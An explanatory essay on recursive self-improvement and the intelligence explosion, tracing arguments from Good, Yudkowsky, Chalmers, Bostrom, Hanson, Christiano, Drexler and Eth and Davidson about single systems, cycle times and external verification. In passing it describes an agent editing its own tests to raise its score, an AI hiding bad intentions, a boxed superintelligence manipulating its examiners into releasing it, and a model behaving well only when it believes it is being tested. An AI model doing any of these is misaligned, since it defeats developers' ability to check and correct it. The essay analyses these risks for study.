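# Runaway recursive self-improvement in a single AI system: its conditions and whether an intelligence explosion needs them

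## The claim and the conditions it names

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system helps produce a better system, which is then better at producing the next. The idea dates from the late 1950s, and many accounts of how AI could cause a catastrophe rely on it. One of those accounts claims that a single system that changes itself, in few places and in fast cycles, could improve faster than anyone outside it can check. Some writers reply that AI progress could speed up just as much across many systems, companies and people at once. Others expect self-improvement to stall before it gets that far.

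The claim comes from two earlier ideas that people tend to treat as one. The British statistician I. J. Good proposed the intelligence explosion, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, contributed the idea of a program that rewrites itself.

### Machines that design machines

Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, already had the core of it: once a machine is good enough, people can set it to designing a better one, and an "explosion" follows. The famous version came six years later. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, argued roughly as follows:

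1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

I. J. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

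Nearly everything up to step 3 follows from the definition. The argument depends mainly on step 4, which Good did little to support. He did not discuss how much better each new machine would be, how long each design would take or what it would cost. Suppose each machine took twice as long to design as the one before and brought half the gain. Steps 1 to 3 would still hold, but progress would peter out. In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good used "explosive" to mean development far faster than any science had ever seen. Development that fast need not reach infinite capability in finite time, which is the strict mathematical sense some later writers give to "explosion". Good also allowed in that essay that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought it probably did not.

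In both essays, the machine that does the designing is separate from the one it designs. The 1962 essay proposed educating a machine, teaching it how it was built, and asking it to design a larger and far more economical one. Self-change comes up only as a bypass for a selfish machine that refused to design its own replacement. In 1962 Good suggested letting such a machine improve itself by becoming larger, and in 1965 Good had it "acquiring new equipment". Both remedies add hardware, and neither involves a program that edits its own code.

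Good did not insist on a single machine either. He expected the machines to communicate with one another, and wrote in the 1962 essay that with tight enough communication it would be "a matter of definition whether we had one machine or several". He did eventually want only one machine, under United Nations control, because he feared that rival machines would come into conflict. This was a political preference, not a condition for the intelligence explosion he predicted.

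Later accounts of Good's argument are less precise. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, credit Good with proposing that machines would one day be smart enough "to make themselves smarter". That is acceptable as loose shorthand for a line of machines, each designing the next, but a reader who knows Good's argument only in that form will picture one mind upgrading itself, which is a different scenario and needs different evidence.

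### Seed AI

The idea of a single AI improving itself has its own source. In *Re: AI*, a mailing-list post of 24 November, Yudkowsky (1999) claimed to have invented the term "seed AI" and defined it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite that code and its own architecture. Two days later, in *Re: seed AI*, he added that he had published the term more than eight months earlier, and conceded that researchers in artificial life might have reinvented it with another meaning. We have only his word for the date he coined the term, though nobody in the exchange disputed it.

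The November post describes a loop in which the AI redesigns itself to be more intelligent, then uses that intelligence to redesign itself again, until it either reaches the limits of the available hardware or becomes able to build nanotechnology. Up to that point, the hardware stays fixed and all the gains come from better software. This type of explosion is now called a software intelligence explosion.

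Two years later, in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), a treatise on how to build an AI that reliably acts well towards people, Yudkowsky named a singular seed AI as his "default" scenario. The treatise includes a table of assumptions for a cautious designer: changes to the AI's architecture are rapid and self-directed, no human input can be counted on while they happen, and the climb to superintelligence takes weeks or hours. "Cautious" here means allowing a wide safety margin, as an engineer might by planning a toll bridge for ten times the expected traffic, although Yudkowsky also thought an ultrarapid takeoff the most likely outcome. He expected a single AI too, but the table lists a single monolithic AI as the *less* cautious assumption, because a designer preparing for the worst should prepare for many AIs with differing goals.

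### What a system can change about itself

A seed AI reads its own source code. That description fits today's AI systems badly, because most of what a language model can do is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The program that runs the weights is short by comparison and reveals little about the model's abilities. Engineers use the term "harness" for the standing instructions (prompts), tools, stored notes and code that turn a bare model into an agent able to carry out tasks over many steps. There is also the training code, which adjusts the weights. "Self-modification" can mean a change to any of these, and the differences between them matter a good deal.

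The harness is the easiest part to change. An agent that keeps misreading dates in spreadsheets might add a line to its own instructions and save a small script for converting dates. The weights don't change, the edit takes effect within minutes, and a person can open the file and read it. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 recent papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) regard this as the most concrete form of an agent rewriting itself.

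An agent can also edit the training code. Suppose it finds a faster way to do one calculation, so that the same chips do a tenth more training per day. The next model the developer trains benefits from this change, but the agent itself does not improve.

When a group of agents trains a successor, it picks the data, sets up the training run and produces a new model with new weights, while the old model still exists, unchanged. Of the current options, this is the closest to what Good described.

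Some of a model's weights can also change while it is in use. When a model meets an unfamiliar kind of puzzle, it can take a few extra training steps on the worked examples before it answers. Researchers call this test-time training, and the changes typically last for one session. The process only partly resembles seed AI, because a standard training rule changes the weights without the model reading and understanding them the way a programmer reads code.

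Turchin and Denkenberger (2018) divide self-improvement differently in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, counting hardware, learning, code and the goal system as separate levels. The goal system is important to include because no test of ability measures a change in a system's goals.

These changes are recursive only if they help the system make further improvements. A chess program that improves by playing against itself does not meet this condition, because getting better at chess does not help it write better training code. Chen and colleagues also distinguish bounded self-refinement, where a system improves against a fixed external standard, from open-ended self-improvement, where it also changes the standard or the process by which it improves. Nearly all the papers they surveyed study the bounded kind, but they note that the most advanced work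 happens inside the leading AI companies and that outsiders see only what those companies publish.

### The three conditions

The claim that a single AI could undergo runaway self-improvement includes three conditions: the improvement occurs within one system, it happens in only a few places, and its cycles are fast. Each condition can hold without the others, although together they sound like one idea.

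A *single system* is hard to define, for the reason Good gave. A developer may run thousands of copies of one model, with identical weights, that pass messages to each other. Whether they count as one system or thousands depends on why one is asking. They are close to one system for someone concerned with flaws, since every copy has the same ones, but they may be thousands for someone trying to switch them off.

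A *locus of improvement* is a place where people or machines propose, test and adopt changes, such as a single program, team or company. A company with ten thousand AI agents has one locus if a single team decides which changes to adopt. A freely downloadable model that a thousand groups modify separately has a thousand loci, even though all the versions descend from the same weights.

*Cycle time* is the time from one adopted improvement to the next one that builds on it. It depends heavily on what is being changed. Edits to a prompt can follow one another within minutes, while a large new model takes weeks or months to train. A short cycle does not guarantee fast progress. An agent that adopts a change every hour, each improving it by 0.01 per cent on some agreed measure, would be about 2.4 times as good after a year. A developer that releases one successor a year, each three times as good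 as the last, would make more progress even though its cycle is 8,760 times as long.

### Two outcomes that people run together

When people say that an AI "runs away", they usually have two things in mind at once.

One condition is self-sustaining acceleration, which means that AI progress grows at a rising rate because AI improves AI, with human labour, computing power and other outside inputs held fixed. Monthly gains of ten per cent, then twelve, then fifteen would be acceleration, but a steady ten per cent every month would not, because the growth rate is constant. Outside inputs are held fixed because a company that keeps doubling its staff and chips could also produce a rising growth rate, even if AI contributed nothing.

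The other outcome is that change outruns external verification, meaning that developers or systems adopt changes faster than outsiders can finish checking them. Suppose a company adopts ten changes a week to an agent and an outside auditor can examine two. After ten weeks, the company has adopted eighty changes that no outsider has examined. This backlog would grow just as fast if the changes were worthless or made the agent worse.

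So outrunning and acceleration can each happen without the other. For example, a developer might train a new model every six months and let outside examiners finish their work before the model may help build the next one. If the gains are 50 per cent, then 100, then 200, progress is accelerating sharply, but every model has still passed its check. A gate is a rule of this sort, under which a changed system may not help make the next change until it has passed its check. *Runaway* is self-sustaining acceleration in which changes are made faster than external verification can be completed.

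Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, put a related comparison into symbols. They write

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t),

where C_AI stands for the consequential capabilities of AI systems at time t, and C_control for the combined ability of developers, governments and others to understand, monitor and interrupt them. If capability grows faster than control, the gap G widens. They are careful about what follows from that. A widening gap does not by itself show that control is inadequate, because the safeguards may have had margin to spare, and a gap that stays put may already be unsafe. Neither quantity has an agreed unit, so nobody can actually compute G. Still, the formula is a decent reminder that a fast-rising C_AI settles nothing until someone has looked at the other term.

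### Two checks that answer different questions

Every self-improvement loop includes an internal check, which tests whether performance went up to determine whether to keep a change. Chen and colleagues build this check into their definition of self-improvement, since "better" always means better according to some evaluator, and they trace the field's characteristic failures to this dependence on an evaluator. In external verification, people or systems outside the loop check whether the changed system is safe and does what its makers claim.

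Suppose an agent that writes software rewrites its own instructions, and the loop keeps the change because the agent's score on a set of programming tests rises from 60 to 70 per cent. The agent may now plan more carefully, or it may have found out how to edit the tests, and the score would be the same in both cases. An outside examiner might catch the cheating, but might equally well approve a change that is safe and useless. Passing either the tests or the examination is therefore weak evidence that a change would pass the other.

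Chen and colleagues report that language models largely fail to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that nearly all the newer systems therefore rely on an "external" signal such as a test suite or a proof checker. These signals are external to the model, but they are part of the internal check, as the term is used here, because they are used to decide which changes to keep. An engineer who approves a change because the score went up is also part of the internal check.

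A loop with an excellent internal check could therefore improve rapidly without external verification, and a loop under close outside scrutiny could still make no progress because it lacks a reliable way to tell improvements from noise. External verification may also be harder than the internal check. In 2001, Yudkowsky's cautious assumptions included an AI whose thinking is opaque and which could probably hide bad intentions if it tried. A test that measures only the score would not detect those intentions and would keep the AI's changes.

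As of late 2026, AI systems speed up AI research. According to Chen and colleagues, Anthropic's AI model, Claude, reportedly wrote over 80 per cent of the company's merged code as of May. Humans still direct the research, and the company says the bottleneck is deciding which problems are worth working on. Whether this arrangement could turn into a runaway depends on two questions. Would a single system, few loci and fast cycles together be enough to produce one? And does either outcome, the acceleration or the outrunning of outside checks, require these conditions?

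## The case that one self-modifying system could run away

Three later writers tried to give Good's argument the support it lacked. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers set out Good's reasoning as premises that a critic could attack one at a time. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky asked how much an AI would gain by using its abilities to improve itself. The philosopher Nick Bostrom reduced the question to a short formula in his book *Superintelligence* (2014).

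### Returns on reinvested thought

Yudkowsky's central quantity is the return on cognitive reinvestment, which is how much extra problem-solving ability a system gains by using its existing ability to find better algorithms or obtain more computing power. He illustrates it with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942. Such a reaction grows if k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to, is above 1, and dies out if k is below 1. Yudkowsky offers this as a simple starting point and says outright that it is no evidence about AI.

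If k is below 1 for AI, the result is what he calls an "intelligence fizzle". Many search problems need exponentially more computing power for each equal step in performance, so each round of self-improvement leads to a smaller one. If k is slightly above 1, AI adds to growth roughly as the world economy does now, and no single AI contributes more than a small part of the total. An intelligence explosion needs both k well above 1 and quick reinvestment.

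The Chicago reactor shows why the second condition matters. Its k was 1.0006, and its neutron count took two minutes to double because 0.6 per cent of the neutrons arrived late, from the decay of fission products. With the same k and no late neutrons, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI that must wait for factories to make new chips is slowed in a similar way, however good its ideas are. If it can instead rewrite its software or rent more servers, it can begin the next round of improvement almost at once.

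Yudkowsky expects most of the gains to come from software, and he uses computer chess as an example. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov, had a rating of about 2,700 and ran at 11.8 billion operations per second. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 at 2.4 billion operations per second. The comparison shows that the software had a lot of room for improvement. It doesn't show whether a program could have found the improvements itself, because human programmers found them.

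### The argument from human evolution

Yudkowsky's main evidence that returns need not diminish quickly is the evolution of the human brain. If intelligence became steeply harder to improve as it rose, natural selection, which works by blind trial and error, should have slowed in the later stages of human evolution. He sees no sign that it did. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus*, a more ape-like ancestor, to *Homo erectus*. Steeply diminishing returns should also have given other species time to catch up, yet none has come close to human intelligence.

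A critic can answer that selection for intelligence probably grew stronger as our ancestors came to compete through intelligence. Each unit of selection might then have produced less and less improvement, with the stronger selection hiding the decline. Yudkowsky accepts that selection probably grew stronger, but replies with a result from population genetics. In a population of N individuals, a mutation that gives its bearers a reproductive advantage s has a chance of about 2s of spreading to everyone, and takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to do so. With an advantage of 3 per cent and a population of 500,000, the chance is 6 per cent and the time is 875 generations. With an advantage of 0.1 per cent, the chance falls to 0.2 per cent and the time rises to more than 26,000 generations. If each improvement had come to give so small an advantage, brain evolution would nearly have stopped.

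This is a decent argument against a hard limit just below the human level, but a much weaker guide to AI. The equations measure reproductive advantage, and a slightly cleverer person might have won many more mates without being much better at tasks like designing algorithms. Yudkowsky admits that sexual selection could inflate the figures in this way, though he thinks only a strained reading of the evidence would show diminishing returns.

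Yudkowsky then "folds in" the curve by having the AI work on itself. Each gain would speed up its search for the next, whereas natural selection got no better at searching as the brains it produced improved. He therefore expects any self-improving system either to get stuck without outside help or to break through into rapid growth, with only a narrow border between the two. AI companies in 2026 seem to be on that border, since AI writes much of their code while people choose the problems. This doesn't refute him, because he was describing systems that work without outside help, but it suggests that the approach to a breakthrough could be long and visible.

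### Bostrom's formula

Bostrom writes the rate of improvement as

dI/dt = O / R,

where I is the system's intelligence, O is optimization power and R is recalcitrance. Optimization power is the amount of effort going into making the system more intelligent, adjusted for how good that effort is. It can come from people, from other programs or from the system itself. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve, or how much of that effort it takes to gain one more unit of intelligence. None of these has an agreed unit, so the formula is useful for organising the argument and useless for forecasting a date.

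At first, people supply nearly all the optimization power. After a point called the crossover, the system supplies most of it. From then on, as the system becomes more intelligent, it works harder or better on improving itself, which makes it more intelligent still.

In a hypothetical example, a system's developers supply a fixed 100 units of effort a month. The system adds units equal to its level of intelligence, so the crossover comes at level 100. If recalcitrance is 20 at that level, the combined 200 units raise the system's intelligence by 10 points a month, a growth rate of 10 per cent.

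If recalcitrance stays constant at 20, the system reaches level 1,000 in about 34 months. The combined effort is then 1,100 units, which adds 55 points a month, while people working alone would still be adding five. But 55 points is a monthly growth rate of 5.5 per cent, and that rate keeps falling towards 5 per cent. This is exponential growth, but it isn't self-sustaining acceleration, because the growth rate does not rise.

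If recalcitrance instead rises in proportion to the system's level, it is 200 when the system reaches 1,000. The same 1,100 units of effort then add 5.5 points a month, or 0.55 per cent. Getting from 100 to 1,000 takes about 146 months, over twelve years, even though the system is doing ten times as much work as its developers by the end.

Passing the crossover therefore doesn't guarantee that the growth rate will keep rising. That requires recalcitrance to fall, or the system's useful effort to grow proportionally faster than its intelligence. If recalcitrance in the example were inversely proportional to intelligence, the equations would give infinite intelligence about fourteen months after the crossover. Yudkowsky's evidence from evolution doesn't establish that the growth rate would rise, because he thinks the record is compatible with strictly linear returns on selection, which correspond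 to constant recalcitrance and a steady growth rate.

Bostrom expects recalcitrance to fall. One of his reasons is that a single missing insight might hold AI back for years, and once someone found it, "the AI might leapfrog from below to radically above human level". Another is an overhang, meaning a stock of computing power or written knowledge that a better program could exploit immediately. He concludes that a fast or medium-speed takeoff is likely, though he does not rule out a slow one. *Superintelligence 6*, a summary of this chapter for an online reading group, restates the argument in steps, but its writer doesn't think it holds.

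A commenter in the discussion of *Superintelligence 6* pointed out a weakness in this argument, which is that an overhang helps only once. After a system has put a store of idle chips to use, that store can't lower recalcitrance any further. The essay *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* adds that returns often diminish as work on a system accumulates, and that even the fall in the cost of computing may reflect growing effort more than falling difficulty. If so, Bostrom's case rests mostly on optimization power growing enormously, and the example above shows how easily rising recalcitrance can cancel out that growth.

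### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers defines three levels. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument then has three premises and a conclusion, and he attaches the proviso "absent defeaters" to all four:

1. AI will exist before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
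3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. So AI++ will arrive before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Chalmers thinks years would be reasonable for the later steps, but his argument doesn't depend on that.

He supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine, which people should eventually be able to emulate, and that evolution produced human intelligence without planning. The second premise depends on what he calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Copying a human brain more and more faithfully is not extendible, because a perfect copy is no cleverer than the original. Machine learning probably is extendible, since people can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer.

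The argument depends most on its third premise, which needs what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He describes how this could fail. A 10 per cent increase might lead to a 5 per cent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on, and the total gain would be only about 21 per cent even if the series never ended. He replies that small differences between people seem to produce large differences in what they design, since Alan Turing designed a computer while an average person designs nothing of importance. But Turing built on a century of other people's mathematics, and a comparison between two humans can't show that the advantage would persist through many generations of machines. The philosopher David Thorstad has since directed his main criticism at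 this growth assumption.

Chalmers also shows that the argument does not need a general quantity called intelligence. A narrower capacity, such as programming ability, would be enough if better programmers could build still better ones, and if the gains carried over to abilities people care about, such as doing science.

Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Some defeaters are situational. A nuclear war could wreck the technology, or energy and money could run short, as resources do in most feedback loops in nature. Others are motivational. People or AIs may not want to build the next system, or may prevent others from building it. Chalmers thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely. His conclusion is therefore compatible with governments halting the process at AI+. Diminishing returns are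 not defeaters, because they would make the third premise false rather than interrupt a process that would otherwise have worked.

### Why they expect one system and fast cycles

The reasons for expecting few loci and short cycles come mostly from Yudkowsky. His first is that an AI could edit the algorithms it thinks with. Humans couldn't rewire their own neurons to think better, so they developed farming, science and computers with essentially the same brains.

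The AI would also have good reason to prefer quick edits to slow investments. Yudkowsky compares an investment that returns a hundredfold in a year with one that returns 1.001 times the stake in an hour. If the AI can keep reinvesting at the hourly rate, it ends the year with about 6,300 times its original stake. By this comparison, changing its software is a better investment than building chip factories for as long as worthwhile software changes remain.

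A single system would also avoid the difficulty of coordinating separate minds. In 1999 Kasparov played chess over the internet against a "World Team" of more than fifty thousand people, with about five thousand voting on a typical move. He won after four months. Yudkowsky takes this as a sign that human brainpower combines poorly, and he expects a well-designed AI to spread over more hardware while remaining one mind with one set of goals. The game can also support the opposite lesson, that even clumsy coordination achieves a good deal, because by Yudkowsky's own account the crowd played far better than its best individual members.

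A machine could also have an advantage in serial speed, the number of steps it can run one after another in a given time. A human neuron fires at most a couple of hundred times a second, while a single processor from 2013 could run about a billion steps in sequence each second. Yudkowsky thinks physics would allow minds a million times faster than ours, which would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds. He is more cautious about how much this speed would help, since much research has to wait for telescopes, particle accelerators or other apparatus. In 2013 he no longer expected faster hardware to be a main driver of an explosion.

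Yudkowsky's last reason is that rivals may not share the decisive insight. Human ancestors pulled away from chimpanzees because their genetic improvements could not spread to the chimpanzee population. Knowledge can spread between countries, so China could grow faster than Australia by importing existing knowledge. Yudkowsky expects AI projects to behave more like species. Their designs may be too different for one to use another's improvements, and the leaders may keep their results secret. If the leading AI then makes a sudden jump in ability, a seven-day lead could become impossible to close.

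In his scenario, that jump comes when the AI can predict protein structures and uses this ability to build molecular nanotechnology, machines made atom by atom. He wrote that nanotechnology was "liable to follow very soon" if structure prediction could be solved by thought alone. DeepMind's AlphaFold, a specialized program, has since predicted the structures of most known proteins, but no such nanotechnology has appeared. A general AI might do more with the same knowledge, but predicting protein structures was a smaller step toward nanotechnology than he supposed.

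Yudkowsky also partly concedes the point about sharing. Chess programs improved faster once programmers began publishing their code. The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky online in 2008, had argued that AIs would trade improvements across a whole economy. By 2013 Yudkowsky found that outcome "not completely unthinkable", though he still leaned towards a single system.

### Why they expect outside checks to fail

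One worry is that people may not have time to react. If systems either get stuck or break through, a system about to break through may look much like the stuck ones. Yudkowsky estimates that going from the start of sustained self-improvement to superintelligence could take anywhere from seconds to years. He estimates that governments react in weeks or months, and individuals with less power in minutes or seconds. He concludes that plans that rely on people noticing and restraining an AI are unlikely to work in the long run.

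That conclusion depends entirely on the returns being large, because a process that takes years leaves plenty of time to react. Yudkowsky deliberately does not study monitoring schemes in the paper. He wants to avoid a circular debate in which one side says that monitoring will prevent an explosion and, when challenged, says that explosions are impossible anyway. He does note that a careful project that required its AI to prove each change correct before adopting it would be at a serious disadvantage against a rival that skipped the proofs.

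The other worry is that the system can respond to the check. A control rod works partly because uranium doesn't push it back out, but an AI may look for ways around an obstacle. Chalmers considers a "leakproof singularity", in which people create AI inside a simulated world and study it before letting it affect theirs. People must observe the AI for it to be useful, and what they observe can influence them. A superintelligence that had read human texts could model its examiners and behave in whatever way would get it released. Chalmers therefore advises giving such a system as little information about humans as possible. Developers today go against this advice by training language models on enormous quantities of human writing before testing them.

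Chalmers is pessimistic about containing AI++, but he thinks isolation might hold earlier systems for a while. He also suggests a "cautious intelligence explosion", in which designers give the first systems a strong aversion to creating successors, so that people can study each generation before deciding whether to allow another. He offers this as a way to improve the odds, without promising that it would work.

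### Which steps need a single system

Few of these arguments require a single system that modifies itself. Yudkowsky asks whether one AI or "a global population of AIs" could reach k above 1, and he counts writing an entirely new AI as self-improvement. In Chalmers's third premise, each system creates a different one. Bostrom's formula gives the same result no matter who supplies the optimization power, so a thousand AIs in fifty laboratories could push a line of models past the crossover if they shared what they learned.

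Fast AI research is enough to make the warning time short if developers adopt the results without waiting. A system does not have to be fast or alone to recognise when it is being checked. Even a single model that is never modified after release could behave well when it believes someone is testing it and badly otherwise.

The claim that whoever gets ahead stays ahead does require improvement to be concentrated in one place. The leader must keep its discoveries to itself and turn them into further gains before anyone else finds them. A company running thousands of AI agents could do that as well as a lone program could. Yudkowsky argues that very high returns would produce a single dominant system. In a deliberately extreme example, he imagines a trick that yields superintelligence five seconds after someone finds it, and remarks that no rival is likely to find the same trick within those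 five seconds. This argument gives no reason to think that very high returns require a single system in the first place.

### Seed AI and trained networks

Deep learning raises a more awkward problem for the idea of an AI that edits its own mind. Yudkowsky thought that designed software would be easier to improve than brains, which he called "undocumented spaghetti code", and his scenario for a single winner includes an AI with a "clean architecture". This fits a program that people wrote line by line, but a trained network is more like a brain in this respect. Although it can open the file that holds its weights, nothing there shows which numbers to change to become a better scientist, so direct access is less of an advantage.

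Defenders can reply that the system doesn't need to understand its weights if it can rewrite the process that produces them. An AI that finds a better learning rule, or a way to get the same result from half the computation, improves the next model without interpreting that model's weights. Chalmers had already named machine learning as an extendible method in 2010, and doubted that anyone would reach AI by programming it directly. In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky also allowed that an explosion could begin in a "soup of self-modifying systems" selected by an automatic test. The objection therefore weakens the case for the seed AI of 1999 far more than it weakens the general idea of recursive self-improvement.

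On this reply, though, each round has to wait for a training run, and the experiments that test new methods need chips as well. These delays slow the process, as delayed neutrons slowed the chain reaction in the Chicago reactor. Edits to the harness avoid the wait for training, but someone would have to show that they can keep producing large gains while the weights stay fixed.

Yudkowsky expects an AI with goals to avoid changes that would alter those goals. A program made of readable code might be able to inspect a proposed change and check that it preserves them. An AI that trains a successor can't read the new weights, so it would have to work out from the successor's behaviour whether they share the same goals.

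## The case that an intelligence explosion needs no single self-modifying system

Many people who doubt that a single AI could undergo runaway self-improvement still expect AI to greatly speed up its own progress. They disagree about how this would happen. Hanson expected a whole economy of people, firms and machines to improve together. The engineer Eric Drexler described a large collection of separate AI services, some of which carry out AI research. More recently, the researchers Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson have described one company running a huge number of copies of the same model.

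### Hanson's economy of small improvements

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued mostly in blog posts in late 2008. The two also debated live in June 2011, and Hanson returned to the subject in 2014, according to Dai and Crowley in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. "Foom" is slang for an AI's sudden leap from modest to overwhelming ability.

Hanson was open to the possibility of very rapid growth. In *Economics of the Singularity* (2008), he estimated that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 900 years under farming, and every 15 years in the industrial era. Another jump in growth on that scale would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months, though two past jumps are thin evidence for a third. He disagreed with Yudkowsky about whether one small project could make such a jump while everyone else made no progress.

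In the debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson first asked readers whether they would invest in UberTool, an imaginary company whose founders plan to build tools that are good for making other tools, keep them secret, use each one to improve the rest, and then take over one industry after another. He then pointed to Douglas Engelbart, who had tried something similar. In the 1960s, Engelbart's laboratory in California developed the computer mouse and early forms of hypertext and on-screen windows, partly so that his team could use these tools to build better ones. The inventions changed computing, but other people turned most of them into products, and Engelbart's team never got far ahead of the rest of the industry.

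Hanson argued that most progress consists of many small improvements made in many places. A laboratory with a clever new program still needs chips, electricity, data and other people's software, all of which improve through the work of thousands of strangers. Trade gives the laboratory access to that work. If it produces one in every hundred useful improvements, it can exchange its own for the other ninety-nine. If it works alone, it must become a hundred times as productive to keep up.

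Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools were "insufficiently recursive". A mouse helps an engineer edit a document but does little to help the engineer have ideas, whereas an AI that improved its own reasoning would improve the most important part of the work. This is a fair explanation of why the mouse didn't lead to an explosion, but it doesn't show that better reasoning would, because research also includes steps that better reasoning can't speed up, such as waiting for an experiment to finish.

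Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about whether a mind's ability comes mainly from a few deep insights into how to think, as Yudkowsky argued, or from a large stock of accumulated knowledge, as Hanson did. The success of language models favors Hanson's view, since much of their ability comes from training on enormous quantities of human writing. But one company can gather that writing and train a single model on it, so the knowledge of millions of people has ended up in a few models with a few owners, which is not the outcome Hanson expected. His conclusion also depends on developers being able to buy or copy one another's improvements quickly, and whether they can is an empirical question about how ideas spread.

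### Weaker versions come first

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, gave a different reason to doubt a sudden local jump. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argued that it is easier to build a slightly worse version of almost anything, which might be slower, more expensive or less reliable, than the thing itself. If many groups are trying to build something valuable, one of them will probably finish a worse version first. So before anyone has an AI that is superb at improving AI, someone should have one that is mediocre at it, and the mediocre AI will already have changed the world before the superb one arrives.

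Christiano accepted that some technologies arrive without a weaker predecessor. The atomic bomb did, because nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones and a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material. He saw no comparable reason to expect a gap in AI, but he still expected a fairly fast transition. He defined a "slow" takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of 19 per cent a year, several times the usual rate.

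Figures from Anthropic fit the argument so far, although the company produced them itself. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that AI completed 26 per cent of the company's research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1 per cent in March. The mediocre version did come first, but the increase took only five months, which leaves less time between versions than the word "slow" suggests.

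Christiano's argument is about the size of the steps, and small steps don't guarantee that many groups will own the systems. One developer could build the mediocre version, then the good one, then the superb one, with no sudden jump, and draw further ahead at each stage. Hanson's conclusion also requires that several groups stay close enough to build the worse versions themselves.

### Drexler's services

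Drexler's account does not involve a self-modifying agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, he starts from how people produce AI. They do research and development, which consists of tasks that AI can take over one at a time.

He calls a system that performs a bounded task a service. A translation service, for example, receives a document, returns it in another language and stops. AI research can be divided among such services. One proposes designs for a new network, another writes the training code, a third prepares the data and a fourth tests the trained network. People choose what to develop, with as much help from AI as they like. Some of the products are better services for AI research, so the next round goes faster.

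The process as a whole improves itself recursively, but no part of it does. The service that proposes designs might help produce its own replacement without reading or editing its own code or having any goal beyond the design it was asked for. Drexler contrasts this recursive improvement of technology with improvement inside a single opaque agent. His version is close to what Good described in 1965, with a research industry in place of the ultraintelligent machine.

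Drexler argued that people could get the benefits of superhuman ability without building a powerful agent with long-term goals, though he didn't claim that such agents are impossible to build. An obvious objection is that dividing a project into bounded jobs can hurt performance. An agent with a record of why last month's experiment failed may choose the next one better than a service given only today's request. Competition could then push developers towards agents with longer memories and broader instructions, even if nobody strictly needs them.

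Developments since 2019 only partly fit Drexler's services model. He pictured many different specialized systems, but developers now tend to use one general model for coding, data preparation, experiments and reports. Chan and colleagues report that the best AI systems complete research tasks that would take human experts hours or days, and that staff at leading companies hand core tasks to teams of these systems. People still assign work as Drexler described, however. An agent usually receives a particular job, tools and a limit on time or computation, and thousands of such jobs go into producing a new model.

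However, a process made up of bounded tasks can still be unbounded. If one service chooses the next project and others carry it out, the research can continue indefinitely even though every job ends on time. A chain of modest services could also produce changes faster than outsiders can examine them. The boundaries between jobs are convenient points for inspection, but someone still has to pause the work there long enough to inspect it properly.

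### Many copies in one company

The most detailed argument for an explosion without a lone self-editing program comes from Eth and Davidson, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025); Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI. They assume that the company's stock of chips stays fixed and ask what better software alone could do. Their mechanism runs as follows:

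1. A company develops AI that can do every task a remote worker at a leading AI developer can do. Building that AI takes far more computation than running one copy of it.
2. After training, the company uses its training chips to run copies. The authors estimated that the chips that trained a leading model in 2025 could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and they expected that number to reach many millions within a few years.
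3. The copies work on AI software. In 2025, the computation needed for a given level of performance was halving roughly every six months, and the authors guess that the extra researchers might shorten this to a month or two.
4. The company uses the better software to run more copies on the same chips, or to train more capable ones. Either change enlarges the research workforce, which then goes back to step 3.

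The copies may be weak researchers at first. If a copy needs thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do only as much as a few thousand people. The authors expect that time to fall as the software improves.

A bigger workforce doesn't ensure that progress keeps accelerating, because good ideas also get harder to find. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last (six, then eighteen), the doublings take two months, then three, then four and a half, and progress slows. If each doubling takes only 50% more papers than the last, the second takes three papers, which the two researchers finish in a month and a half. Each doubling then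 takes a quarter less time than the one before, and the equations give infinite progress after eight months.

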